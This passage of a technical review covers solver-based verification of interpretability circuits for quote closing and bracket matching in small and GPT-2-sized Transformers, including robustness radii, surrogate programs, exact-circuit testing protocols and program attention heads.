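The comment and the long list test different things. Any model that counts open brackets without recognising comments would make the comment error, whether it averages, adds or keeps a perfect running count. The error is evidence that the model does not parse Python properly, but it does not distinguish averaging from other ways of counting. Long lists distinguish them better, because a running count of two stays at two however many numbers follow.

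Other mechanisms can also weaken with length. For example, a head that attends to brackets may lose a little attention to each additional token. Measurements of channel 1249 link the error more closely to this circuit, since Gao and colleagues report that the effect "correlates exactly" with the channel's activation. But the effect and the activation both change as the list grows, so a more direct test would be to hold the channel at its short-list value while the model processes a long list. If dilution causes the error, the model should predict `]]` again.

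The failures also show that channel 1249 carries the density of open brackets, which matches nesting depth only when prompts have similar lengths. In the invented example, a nested list of 20 tokens and a flat list of 10 both produce 0.1. Causal scrubbing, a stricter way to test circuit explanations, would expose this difference. Researchers swap activations that the explanation treats as equivalent and check whether performance drops. Swapping the "depth two" value from a long list into a short one would make the short list look flat. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits in general do not fully meet this standard.

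Gao and colleagues describe their accounts of the harder circuits as partial but "predictive of model behavior". Their account of the bracket circuit fits that description, since the formula k/n was enough to find two kinds of error even though the omitted parts have 1,217 edges.

The formula also predicts that adding an irrelevant bracket can correct the circuit's answer, which most alternatives to averaging would not predict. With the threshold at 0.15, the circuit wrongly answers `]` for a nested list of 16 tokens, whose average is 0.125. Adding the two-token comment `# [` before the list raises the average to 3/18, or about 0.167, so the circuit should then answer correctly.

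## Solver checks on an 8,000-parameter model

Gao and colleagues found the comment error and the long-list error by using the formula k/n to work out which inputs should break it. If a circuit is small enough, a solver can do this search. A solver is a program that takes a logical statement and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Somani, an independent researcher, used one to check circuits for quote closing and bracket type in a very small Transformer. His preprint appeared in May 2026, and he revised it in July.

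### The model and its inputs

Somani trained the model on both tasks together and stopped when it chose the right candidate token on all 128 inputs for each task. He then extracted a separate circuit for each one, using zero ablation to delete edges between whole components.

The paper gives the number of inputs but does not specify how they are built, including the sequence lengths, the filler tokens, and the positions where the opener can appear. These details affect what a proof over the domain establishes. If the opener always comes first, as in the invented example from the first section, checking the circuit's answers cannot rule out the rule "copy the first token".

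The domains also contain only 256 inputs in total. The model has roughly 31 parameters for each input, so it may have room to store answers instead of learning a general rule. A circuit with few edges doesn't rule this out, because a single edge between whole components can carry many numbers.

### Arithmetic that a solver can handle

The checks use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. SMT solvers handle linear arithmetic split into cases well, which includes sums, multiplication by fixed numbers, comparisons, and rules such as "if x is negative, halve it". An ordinary Transformer contains several operations that don't fit this form. Softmax uses exponentials. LayerNorm, which rescales each layer's input from the residual stream, uses a square root and a division. GPT-2's MLP neurons use a smooth curve called GELU.

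Somani has a replacement for each of them:

- Sparsemax takes the place of softmax. It returns the non-negative weights, adding up to one, that lie closest to the scores. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, it subtracts 1.25 from each and sets negative results to zero, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.
- LeakyReLU takes the place of GELU. It leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a fixed constant.
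- Signed L1 BandNorm takes the place of LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean, separates the positive values from the negative ones, and keeps the total size of each group within a fixed band. It then puts the groups back together, subtracts the mean again, and applies a learned scale and shift.

All three consist of a finite number of cases, each with a linear formula. Sparsemax also makes attention easier to interpret. In the hand-made quote-closing head, it would give the opener a weight of exactly 1 and the other tokens exactly 0, whereas softmax only came close to those weights.

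Attention still multiplies variables together, both when it compares queries with keys and when it applies attention weights to values. An SMT solver can represent these products, but they make its search much harder. The search remains feasible for a model with 8,000 parameters.

### Four properties of a circuit

Write C for the circuit, E for its set of edges, and C − e for the circuit without edge e. As before, D is the declared domain, P is the reference program, and d_T is the projected decision. Somani asks whether the circuit has four properties:

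| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference program | The circuit chooses the right candidate on every input | For all x in D: d_T(C, x) = P(x) |
| Invariance | Changing irrelevant content never changes the choice | For all x, x′ in D: if R(x, x′), then d_T(C, x) = d_T(C, x′) |
| Edge necessity | Deleting any single edge changes the choice on at least one input | For every e in E, there is an x in D with d_T(C, x) ≠ d_T(C − e, x) |
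| Robustness | Small changes to the final residual vector never change the choice | For all x in D, and all η whose coordinates lie between −ε and ε: G(r(x) + η) = G(r(x)) |

The researcher declares the relation R, which links inputs that differ only in content that should not matter, such as `"abd` and `"cab`. In the last row, r(x) is the residual vector that the circuit produces after its last layer, and G is the remaining step from that vector to a choice between the candidates. The radius ε is the most that each coordinate of the vector may move in either direction, and all coordinates may move at once.

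Invariance adds little once a circuit has passed the agreement test. If R links only inputs with the same right answer, a circuit that is right on all of them must give linked inputs the same answer. Invariance is more useful for describing circuits that make mistakes. It distinguishes a circuit that always chooses the wrong quotation mark, which is invariant, from one that fails only when the filler contains a `b`, which is not.

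Edge necessity is a weaker condition than it sounds, because an edge counts as necessary if deleting it alone makes the circuit fail on just one of 128 inputs. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 logit before two edges, a and b, contribute. On one prompt, a adds 3 to the lead and b subtracts 3, and on another prompt they do the reverse. Deleting a changes the lead on the first prompt to −2, and deleting b does the same on the second, so both edges are necessary. But deleting both leaves the lead at 1 on each prompt, so the circuit still works. Somani accordingly does not claim that his circuits are the smallest possible.

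Every edge passes almost automatically when a circuit is a single chain from the embeddings to the logits, because cutting any edge disconnects the logits from the prompt. The circuit then gives the same answer to every input, which is wrong for half of a balanced domain.

### How a failed search proves a claim

Three of the four properties say that something holds for all inputs. To prove such a claim, the verifier gives the solver its negation. For agreement, the question is

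Is there an x in D for which d_T(C, x) ≠ P(x)?

If the solver proves that no such x exists ("unsatisfiable"), the circuit agrees with P throughout D. If it finds one ("satisfiable"), the circuit disagrees with P on that input. Other fields use the same method. *Agora* (2024), a system for checking whether compiled programs obey security policies, turns each claim "A implies B" into a search for a case where A holds and B does not.

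Here is an invented example, small enough to solve by hand. Let s be +1 if the opener is a double quote and −1 if it is a single quote, and let f be the combined effect of the filler tokens, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The double quote's logit minus the single quote's is 4s + f. The circuit fails if either of these is possible:

- s = +1 and 4s + f ≤ 0
- s = −1 and 4s + f ≥ 0

The first holds only if f is −4 or lower, and the second only if f is 4 or higher. The allowed range includes no such values, so the negation is unsatisfiable and the circuit is correct for every allowed value of f. If f could range from −5 to 5, the solver might return s = +1 and f = −4.5 as a counterexample, because the double quote's lead would then be −0.5.

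Edge necessity, by contrast, is a claim that a certain kind of input exists, so the solver searches for one directly. A result of "satisfiable" confirms the claim, and the input the solver returns is the evidence.

An "unsatisfiable" answer supports a claim only if the formula encodes that claim correctly. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) makes this point about Verus, a program verifier that relies on the solver Z3. A certificate can prove that a query has no solution, but not that the query has its intended meaning. The same problem would arise with quotation marks if a mistake in the encoding of D required the opener to be both single and double. D would then contain no inputs, so the solver would find no counterexample to any claim about all inputs in D, and every such claim would appear proven.

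Somani guards against such errors by running the circuit on every input in PyTorch, which also runs the network, before he builds the queries. He also tests whether the encoded circuit agrees with the original. The solver itself could contain a bug, since, as *Agora* points out, Z3 alone has 532,000 lines of code. The proofs also concern a version of the circuit that uses exact real or rational numbers, while PyTorch rounds. If two candidates' logits were nearly equal, rounding could reverse a decision that is correct in the exact version.

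### What running every input already settles

A simple loop over the inputs is enough to determine agreement, so for Somani the solver's agreement result mainly checks the extraction and the encoding. Checking invariance needs no further runs, because it only compares answers the loop has already produced.

A loop can also check edge necessity, which he lists among the things the solver adds. Trying every input with each edge deleted in turn takes 3 × 128 = 384 runs for a circuit with three edges, and 768 for one with six. The solver may be a convenient way to find the inputs, but it isn't needed for that at this size.

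Robustness is the exception, because there are infinitely many ways to move a vector within a given radius. Testing a thousand random changes would give only weak evidence. In a vector with 32 coordinates, for example, the most harmful change pushes each coordinate in one particular direction, and a random change has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of matching all 32 directions. Reasoning with formulas can prove robustness over the whole range at once, which testing cannot do.

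The solver also puts all four properties into one format and returns a specific input when a property fails. This appeals to Somani because of his broader goal for interpretability. In his essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, he argues that the field should aim at "debuggability": researchers should be able to trace a failure to a mechanism, change that mechanism, and certify that the change preserves the desired behavior on a bounded domain. Such a certificate has to cover every input in the domain, not just a sample.

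### Verified, then "unknown" after retraining

Both circuits passed all four checks in the first model:

| Task | Inputs | Edges | Agreement, invariance and edge necessity | Robustness at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote closing | 128 | 3 | Verified | Verified |
| Bracket type | 128 | 6 | Verified | Verified |

The bracket circuit has twice as many edges as the quote circuit, although the two tasks follow the same rule with different symbols. This doesn't show that brackets are harder, because the extraction does not guarantee the smallest circuit and the number of edges also depends on the training run. When Somani later compared how hard different versions of the model were to verify, for example, the quote circuit had five edges.

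He then retrained the model with the same intended architecture, and the robustness check failed to give an answer. For both tasks it returned "unknown". The cause lies in how the verifier deals with the last normalization step, BandNorm, which follows a different linear formula in different regions, or branches. For each input, the verifier works in three steps:

1. Find the branch that BandNorm uses for the unchanged residual vector.
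2. Check that every vector within the radius ε stays in that branch.
3. Check that no vector within the radius changes the decision, using that branch's formula.

If the second step fails, the verifier stops and reports "unknown", because one branch's formula is not valid for vectors that belong to another. This result does not mean that the verifier found a wrong decision.

The verifier can report "unknown" even when the model's decision is far from changing. Suppose g(r) = r when r is at least 0 and g(r) = r/2 when r is negative, and the model chooses the double quote whenever g(r) + 3 is positive. If r starts at 0.004 and the radius is 0.01, r can range from −0.006 to 0.014. This range crosses the branch boundary at 0, so the verifier would report "unknown". But g(r) + 3 is always at least 2.997, well above the threshold of 0.

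In this example, shrinking the radius to 0.001 would solve the problem, because r would stay between 0.003 and 0.005. But Somani tested radii of 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01, and got "unknown" every time. In each task, exactly 64 of the 128 inputs were too close to a boundary. None of the tests found a wrong decision.

Somani suspects that 64 reflects some class of inputs, since numerical noise would be unlikely to pick out exactly half of each domain. If the domains are balanced, opener type would be an obvious candidate, because it splits each domain into halves of 64. He cautions that the pattern comes from one training run.

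*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* calls for margins around branch decisions, so that a small perturbation cannot switch the branch and invalidate the explanation. Both models solved the task, but only the first happened to have enough margin at the last normalization step. Ordinary training does not reward a model for staying away from these boundaries.

A more thorough verifier could treat each side of a boundary separately, but every additional boundary within the radius can double the number of cases. Somani instead trained a matching model without normalization, which passed the robustness check for both tasks at all four radii. The queries also shrank, from about 113,000 logical statements per edge to about 66,000 for a quote circuit with the same five edges.

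### The radius without normalization

Without the final normalization, robustness reduces to a short formula. The logit of token t is now a linear function of the final residual vector r:

ℓ_t(r) = u_t · r + b_t,

where u_t is the token's unembedding vector, a learned list of weights, and b_t is a constant. Let y be the token that the circuit chooses and t the other candidate. The margin is the difference between their logits:

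m = ℓ_y(r) − ℓ_t(r).

A change η to the residual vector changes the margin by (u_y − u_t) · η. The most damaging η moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. The loss is then ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two unembedding vectors. This sum is their L1 distance, written ‖u_y − u_t‖₁. The decision therefore survives every allowed change exactly when

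m > ε ‖u_y − u_t‖₁,

and the largest radius that the input can tolerate is

ρ = m / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁.

With more than two candidates, the calculation is the same for each competitor, and ρ is the smallest result.

To try this with invented numbers, take a residual vector with three coordinates, r = (0.4, −0.1, 0.7), and set both constants to zero.

| | Unembedding vector | Logit at r | Logit after the worst change |
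|---|---|---|---|
| Double quote | (1, −0.5, 0.2) | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Single quote | (−1, 0.5, 0.2) | −0.31 | 0.14 |

The margin is 0.59 + 0.31 = 0.9. The unembedding vectors differ by 2, 1 and 0 in absolute terms, so their L1 distance is 3 and the radius is 0.9 / 3 = 0.3. In the last column, lowering the first coordinate by 0.3 and raising the second by 0.3 gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), where the two logits are equal. At a radius of 0.01, the margin can fall only to 0.87.

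When there are only two candidates, the L1 distance is the same for every prompt, so the least robust input is the one with the smallest margin. In the invented case, the whole domain is robust at 0.01 if every margin is above 0.03. A researcher can check that by running the 128 inputs and finding the smallest margin. Without normalization, a solver is therefore barely needed even for robustness, the one property that seemed to require it.

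As a measure of confidence, the radius has the advantage over the margin that it does not change when all the logits are rescaled. Multiplying them by 4, as in the recalibration step of Gao and colleagues, multiplies both the margin and the L1 distance by 4, so ρ stays the same. But the radius does depend on the scale of the residual vectors. If one model's residual vectors are ten times as long as another's and its unembedding weights are a tenth as large, the two models produce the same logits, but the first has ten times the radius. A radius of 0.01 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the coordinates of r usually are.

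The property also concerns only the last step of the computation. It does not cover changes to the prompt or to earlier layers, except where their total effect on the final vector stays within ε. If the final residual vectors of a circuit and the full model never differ by more than ε in any coordinate, a robustness proof for the circuit also guarantees that the full model makes the same choices. This condition is hard to meet at ε = 0.01, because extracting the circuit removes everything that the deleted edges carried.

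### Testing a program through a surrogate

Direct proofs require a model whose operations the solver can handle. The circuits of Gao and colleagues come from models with ordinary softmax attention, so Somani used an indirect method. He had described it in a January 2026 post about his project *Symbolic Circuit Distillation*, which aims to turn a pruned circuit into a short Python program and prove the two equivalent.

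*Symbolic Circuit Distillation* starts from a circuit's answers on a bounded set of token sequences, typically 5 to 10 tokens long and over a small alphabet. Somani trains a much simpler surrogate network to reproduce these answers. The surrogate has only ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero, so it is easy to encode for the solver. He then searches a set of templates he wrote by hand for a program that fits the examples. Most templates read the tokens one by one and update a small memory, such as a counter, a switch that flips back and forth, or a state with a few possible values. Finally, the solver looks for a sequence on which the program and the surrogate disagree.

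The proof has two links. Write S for the surrogate, C for the circuit and Q for the proposed program. Then

- d_T(S, x) = d_T(C, x) for all x in D, and
- Q(x) = d_T(S, x) for all x in D.

If the circuit matches the surrogate on D and the surrogate matches the program, then the circuit and the program give the same answers on D. The solver proves only the second match. Establishing the first requires running the circuit on every sequence in D and comparing its answers with the surrogate's. If someone compares only a sample, the solver's proof still holds for the surrogate, but the circuit might behave differently on the sequences left out.

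If the first link has been checked on every sequence in D, the surrogate is arguably unnecessary, because that check already gives the circuit's answer to each sequence, and the program could be compared with those answers directly. An alphabet of three tokens gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of length 10, few enough to check them all. The surrogate would be more useful on a domain too large to list, but there the first link could only be checked on a sample.

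Somani applied the method to quote closing and to bracket depth (not bracket type). For bracket depth, the search found a compact program, and the solver proved that this program matched the surrogate on the whole domain. The program also gave the same answers as the teacher, Somani's name for the behavior the surrogate imitates.

This proof is compatible with the long-list errors described in the previous section, because it covers only short sequences and those errors appear when prompts become much longer. If all prompts have the same length, averaging and counting are equivalent. At 10 tokens, an average above 0.15 means more than 1.5 open brackets, which is two or more. A program that counts brackets could therefore pass every check against a circuit that averages them at 10 tokens, but differ from it at 20.

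For quote closing, the best program agreed with the teacher on 100 percent of the examples used to fit and select it, but the solver found a three-token sequence on which they disagree, `[!, ", !]`. The program answers with a double quote, while the teacher and the surrogate both answer with a single quote.

The only quotation mark in the sequence is a double one, so under the ordinary quote-closing rule the program is right and the teacher is wrong. But the program was supposed to explain what the teacher does, including its mistakes, so it fails as an explanation. Somani concludes that a perfect score on a dataset does not prove equivalence.

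He does not explain why the teacher prefers the single quote. The sequence looks nothing like the prompts Gao and colleagues used to prune their circuit, where the opener is always the token `("` or `('`. A detector tuned to those two tokens might barely respond to a quotation mark without the parenthesis, so some small constant elsewhere could decide the answer. Testing this explanation would require measuring the detector's activation on the sequence.

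The one counterexample rules out every program that answers "double" on this input, including three of the rules from the first section: copy the first quotation mark, copy the last one, and answer "single" only if the number of single quotes is odd. It does not rule out "copy the first token, and answer single if that token is not a quotation mark", because that rule gives the same answer as the teacher here.

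Somani's conclusion extends beyond the single input, but it applies only to his restricted family of templates. No program in that family matches the teacher on the whole bounded domain. A program outside the family can match it, because the domain is finite and a program can simply list every input with the teacher's answer. Such a list would pass the solver's check but explain nothing, so the templates have to restrict the search to programs short enough to count as explanations, which the solver cannot do.

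## Searching for exact circuits at GPT-2 scale

Every proof in the previous section concerns either a model with about 8,000 parameters or a surrogate for a circuit. Somani also looked for quote-closing and bracket-type circuits in a densely trained model the size of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. Encoding an extracted circuit for a solver is impractical at this size, because attention multiplies vectors of 768 coordinates together. But running a circuit on a prompt takes little compute, so he tested whether a circuit that is right on every prompt used to find it is also right on new ones.

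### Taking LayerNorm out of a trained model

The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Somani trained it on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, with sparsemax in place of softmax and LeakyReLU in place of GELU. These changes raised the loss on held-out text only slightly, to 3.1969 from 3.1340 for an ordinary GPT-2 that he trained in the same way. BandNorm, the solver-friendly replacement for LayerNorm, raised the loss more, to 3.3180 in a model with no other changes.

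He therefore trained with LayerNorm and removed it afterwards. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, had already done this for GPT-2 models up to GPT-2 XL. LayerNorm turns a residual vector r into

γ ⊙ (r − mean(r)) / σ(r) + β,

where σ(r) is the standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Only the division by σ(r) is a problem for a solver, since everything else is linear. During 5,000 steps of further training, Somani replaced σ(r) with a fixed number at each of the 25 places where the model normalizes. Once the divisor is fixed, the whole formula can merge into the weights of whatever reads the result. For example, dividing by 0.5 and then multiplying by a weight of 3 is the same as multiplying by a weight of 6.

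The loss after the removal was 3.2056, an increase of 0.0087. This means the geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token fell by about 0.9 percent. The modified model predicts web text almost as well as before, but its circuits may differ from those in OpenAI's original GPT-2.

### Testing each circuit once

The 128 prompts in Somani's pilot experiment were 16 templates, each repeated eight times, so a circuit that scored 128 out of 128 had been right on only 16 distinct inputs. He keeps the pilot's records but does not count them as evidence that the circuits generalize.

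He then ran three rounds, called Protocols A, B and C, generating prompts by a fixed procedure that did not depend on the model's answers. In each round, he chose a circuit using a set of development prompts and tested it once on prompts he had not used to choose it. He then added those test prompts to the development set and used new test prompts in the next round.

Testing only once matters because repeated attempts can produce a pass by luck. Suppose someone has ten candidate circuits, each wrong on 1 prompt in 256. Each has a 37 percent chance of passing a test of 256 random prompts without an error. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 99 percent. Reporting only the one that passed would make a flawed circuit look exact.

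As in the small model, Somani compared only the candidate closing tokens and replaced the output of deleted parts with zero. The results were:

| Protocol | Development prompts | New prompts | Quote circuit: right on new prompts | Bracket circuit: right on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 (17 edges) | 512 (340 edges) |

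The bracket circuit in Protocol A was right on all 256 development prompts but failed on nine of the new ones. Doubling the development set reduced the failures to one. Somani then suspected his method of choosing circuits, which had favored the smallest. For Protocol C, he decided in advance to prefer the circuit with the largest worst-case margin and to use the number of edges only to break ties. The worst-case margin is the smallest lead that the right token has over the wrong one on any development prompt. A slightly different prompt could easily reverse a lead of only 0.01.

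With this rule, the bracket circuit passed, but it had grown to 340 edges and 158 nodes, including all 144 attention heads. The other 14 nodes match the 12 MLP layers, the embeddings and the logits, so the extraction seems to have removed no nodes. Somani describes such a graph as "effectively unpruned". That may be too strong for the edges, since 340 is about 3 percent of the 11,611 there would be if every part could feed every later part, with one edge per pair. Still, a circuit that includes every head does not narrow down where in the model a researcher should look.

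The quote circuit stayed small, but it gave the wrong answer on one double-quote prompt. Somani did not choose another circuit using the same test, so in the final round he found no circuit for either task that was both sparse and exact on new prompts. He later obtained a three-edge quote circuit by modifying the model. His abstract presents it alongside the 340-edge bracket circuit, although he discovered the bracket circuit rather than constructing it.

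### Near-exact and exact

A claim that a circuit is right on every input in a domain is false if the circuit gets even one input wrong. A score of 511 out of 512 (99.8 percent) therefore disproves the claim, even though it is excellent by the usual standards of machine learning.

The two scores are also useful for different purposes. A 17-edge circuit that fails on one of 512 prompts is strong evidence about which parts of the model contribute most to its behavior, but anyone who wants a guarantee has to know about the failure. The whole model is an exact circuit on any domain where it makes no mistakes, so exactness is informative about the mechanism only together with the circuit's size.

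A circuit that passes a test can still fail on other prompts. A circuit that is wrong on 1 prompt in 500 has a 60 percent chance of passing a test of 256 randomly drawn prompts and a 36 percent chance of passing a test of 512. The quote results in the three protocols are therefore compatible with the same error rate in all three. An error may have appeared in protocol C simply because its test had twice as many prompts. The perfect score of the large bracket circuit also does not rule out an error rate of 1 in 500.

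A circuit's rare failures may not be random. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from the full model. One circuit, from GPT-2 small, handles indirect object identification. Given "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a necklace to", for example, the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 altered prompts, which supplied the replacement values for everything outside the circuit. They then measured the KL divergence between the output distributions of the circuit and the full model, which is zero when the two are identical. The average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64.

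Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but respond to romantic objects. If so, the circuit is missing part of the mechanism, and averaging over all prompts would hide the gap. Somani's one double-quote failure could likewise belong to a larger class of prompts, but one example is not enough to tell.

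Random checks can miss such gaps even when there are many of them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced this circuit, compared it with a simpler one. For each circuit, the researchers removed the same parts from the circuit and the full model, then measured the gap between their behavior. The simpler circuit was clearly worse when the parts were chosen at random, but the two circuits had similarly large gaps when the researchers searched for the parts whose removal produced the largest ones.

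Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also tested a less fragile circuit in GPT-2 small. It performs the greater-than task, where the model completes a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit and the model had the same most likely answer.

### Why would brackets need more heads?

Quote closing and bracket type follow the same rule, so Somani argues that the complexity of the algorithm can't explain the difference between 17 edges and 340. He attributes the difference to how this particular model distributes the two behaviors, with quote closing concentrated in a few parts and bracket type spread over many heads.

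Other research makes it plausible that dense models handle brackets diffusely. *Failure by Interference* measured which attention heads and neurons promote the right number of closing parentheses. A small group promoted a given number in most of the cases where it was right, but none had high precision, because they also promoted that number in many cases where it was wrong. A model built from such components has to combine several of them to answer reliably. The study did not look at quotation marks, so it can't show that models handle brackets more diffusely than quotes.

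The tasks may also differ in more than their symbols. A closing quotation mark is the same character as the opening one, whereas `]` is a different character from `[`. GPT-2 uses one set of vectors both to represent input tokens and to compute the logits of output tokens. If Somani's version does the same, a head that copies the opener's embedding to the end of the prompt may already raise the logit of the correct quotation mark. Copying `[` would promote another `[`, so the model needs an extra step to get from each opening bracket to its partner. That step could matter a lot in a model that already has heads for copying tokens.

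Tokenization could add to the difference. GPT-2's tokenizer treats a bracket or quotation mark with a space before it as a different token from the same mark without one. If a task's openers appear as several different tokens, the model has to recognize all of them. Somani recorded the candidate tokens, the positions of the openers and the range of prompt lengths for his prompt sets, but he does not report a comparison that matches these between the two tasks, so part of the difference could come from the prompts.

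Another possible cause is how often the symbols occur in training. Quotations are common on web pages, while curly brackets are probably rare outside code. Dedicating a head to a rare symbol improves a model's predictions little, so the model may instead rely on weak contributions from heads that mainly do other things. This is compatible with Somani's reading and would explain why the model distributes the behaviors differently, but he gives no counts of the symbols. One could test the idea by adding bracketed text to the training data until the two tasks are about equally common, then checking whether the bracket circuit shrinks.

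Frequency in web text may not fully explain why the bracket circuit is larger, since it was also larger in the small model, where both tasks had the same number of inputs. But this is weak evidence, because neither of the small model's circuits is necessarily the smallest possible.

The same limitation applies to the 340 edges. Protocol C's rule selects the circuit with the larger margin, even if that circuit has hundreds more edges. If two bracket circuits were both right on every development prompt, one with 40 edges and a worst-case margin of 0.4 and the other with 340 edges and a worst-case margin of 0.5, the rule would select the larger circuit and leave the smaller one untested. Somani's statement that bracket extraction is "exact only with all 144 heads" is therefore true of the circuits he selected and tested, but it does not establish that an exact circuit needs all 144.

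Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified Circuits* how much a selection rule can matter in GPT-2 small. They ran a standard discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the prompts and kept only the edges that it selected consistently. To reach 100 percent accuracy on held-out prompts, the standard method needed 30 percent of the model's edges for indirect object identification and 4 percent for the greater-than task. The new rule needed 12.9 percent and 1 percent.

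These figures also support Somani in one respect, since under either rule one behavior takes several times as many edges as another in the same dense model. Here, though, the two tasks require different algorithms. Choosing stable edges did not make every circuit exact. On a harder version of indirect object identification with a shifted set of prompts, the more selective rule raised accuracy from 85 to 91 percent.

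Somani applied the margin-first rule to both tasks, so the rule alone does not explain why only the bracket circuit became so large, though it could still have exaggerated a modest difference. All the results also come from one trained model, and the small model's robustness results varied between training runs. The result would be much harder to attribute to chance if several GPT-2-sized models, trained from different random starting points, all needed many more heads for brackets than for quotes.

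Finally, zero ablation may have kept heads in the bracket circuit that carry no information about the opener. Here is an invented example. Let the lead of `]` over `}` be the sum of three contributions:

- One head adds +2 after a square opener and −2 after a curly one.
- An MLP layer always adds 3.
- Thirty other heads each subtract 0.1, whatever the prompt.

In the full model, the 3 from the MLP layer and the −3 from the thirty heads cancel, so the lead is +2 or −2 and the answer is always right. With all thirty heads set to zero, the lead becomes 5 or 1, and the circuit answers `]` every time. If the MLP layer stays, the circuit needs at least 11 of the thirty heads to get the curly prompts right. With mean ablation, each removed head would still contribute −0.1, so the circuit could leave out all thirty. A circuit found by zero ablation can therefore include many heads even when only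 one head carries the bracket's type.

If a sparse circuit has lost the heads that correct a constant preference for `]`, it should fail mostly on prompts where `}` is right. Checking the nine failures in Protocol A for this pattern would be a first test.

Removing LayerNorm makes a more direct test possible. Without a final normalization, one candidate's lead over the other is the sum of the contributions each part of the model writes into the residual stream at the last position, plus a constant. A researcher could switch the opener in a prompt and record how much each head's contribution to the lead changes. Small changes across many heads would support Somani's account of a distributed behavior. If only a few heads' contributions changed, zero ablation would more likely explain much of the circuit's size. The sum covers only direct effects on the logits, so the researcher would also have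 to trace the heads that act through later layers.

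## A quote circuit built to be verified at GPT-2 scale

Somani's last search at GPT-2 scale found no circuit that was both sparse and exact on new prompts, so he changed the model. He concluded from the failed searches that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". He replaced part of the model's attention with a symbolic rule, trained a small number of weights around the rule, and proved all four properties for a quote-closing circuit with three edges.

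### Attention heads that follow a fixed rule

Attention is still the main obstacle for a solver, because it multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. Instead of queries and keys, a program head has a fixed rule that determines where it attends, using only the tokens and their positions. Somani's rules can refer to particular tokens and to absolute or relative positions, and can combine these conditions with "and", "or" and "not". An invented example for quote closing is "attend to the most recent earlier token that is `"` or `'`".

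The rest of the head stays neural. If the rule selects position 3, the head writes

W_O W_V x_3

into the residual stream, where x_3 is the vector it reads at position 3, W_V turns that vector into a value, and W_O turns the value into what the head writes. For any given prompt the rule's choice is fixed, so the attention weights are constants. Once training is over, W_V and W_O are constants as well. What remains is linear in x_3, and both kinds of product are gone.

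*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) keeps the products and describes sets of nearby inputs in a form that can represent query-key products exactly, as long as no LayerNorm comes before them. Its guarantees cover small neighbourhoods around an input, whereas Somani wants one claim about a whole list of prompts.

A readable rule also lets anyone see whether a program head follows "copy the first token" or "find the opener", which answers alone could not distinguish in the 128-input example at the start.

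A model can attend correctly and still give a wrong answer, because learned weights determine how the selected information is used. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) gives an example from Transformer Programs, an architecture whose trained models convert into Python code. One program, trained to report how often each value occurs in a list, was right on every sampled test, but given seven copies of the number 4, it output six. Its attention rule had counted seven correctly, but no training example had required the answer "seven", so the output layer had no such label. A proof about a program head therefore has to include the weights applied to its output.

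### The small model learned to avoid the program

Somani first tried program heads in the 8,000-parameter model. For each head in the circuit, he looked for a rule that gave the right projected decision on every input in the domain. He did not require the rule to reproduce the head's attention pattern, since different patterns can lead to the same decisions. The rules he accepted still selected positions similar to those the heads selected, with an overlap (shared positions divided by all positions either one selected) of 0.69 to 0.88. Sparsemax probably helped, because a short rule can more easily describe a few positions, and attention fell on an average of 1.33 positions with sparsemax, compared with 3.5 with softmax.

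He then retrained the model to restore its performance with the programs in place. Ordinary retraining restored it, but the model had learned to solve the task without using the programs. In one run, the KL divergence was 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, an almost perfect match in output, but the program was still unnecessary.

A toy calculation shows why the training loss does not prevent this. Let s be +1 after a double quote and −1 after a single one, and let the double quote's lead over the single quote be

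a·s + b·s,

where the first term comes through the program and the second through some other route. With a = 2 and b = 0, the program does all the work. With a = 0 and b = 2, it does none. Both settings give the same answers with the same confidence, so a loss computed from the answers cannot favour one over the other.

Somani next changed the training objective so that each program mattered individually. Each one then did, but when he extracted the circuit again, it ran through a later head that had not been part of it before. This head used ordinary learned attention, with the products that the programs were supposed to remove.

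The third objective suppressed the programs one at a time and all together, both in the full model and in the circuit he had specified in advance. He also replaced the new head with a program and extracted the circuit again. The resulting quote and bracket circuits contained no query-key products and passed all four checks. The solver's formulas for the quote circuit had about 31,000 logical statements per edge, down from 66,000 in the version without normalization that kept its learned attention. The two circuits have different edges, so only the per-edge counts are comparable.

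One round of chasing the mechanism was enough in a tiny model. With 144 heads available, it could have gone on much longer.

### Training that cannot create a bypass

At GPT-2 scale, Somani therefore froze every parameter outside the program heads and trained only the heads' value and output matrices. In a standard GPT-2 small, each head has 64 channels and the residual stream has 768, so a head's two matrices contain 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 weights, less than 0.1 percent of the model. He also published a hash of every frozen parameter, a short fingerprint that would change if the parameter did.

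The argument that this cannot create a new bypass has four steps. Let θ denote the frozen parameters, φ the trainable weights in the program heads, and L a lesion that sets all the program heads' outputs to zero.

1. The weights in φ affect the model only through what the program heads write.
2. After the lesion, the program heads write nothing, so the model's output depends only on θ.
3. Calibration, as he calls this training, changes φ and leaves θ alone.
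4. The lesioned model therefore gives the same output before and after calibration, on every possible prompt x:

L(M(θ, φ_after))(x) = L(M(θ, φ_before))(x).

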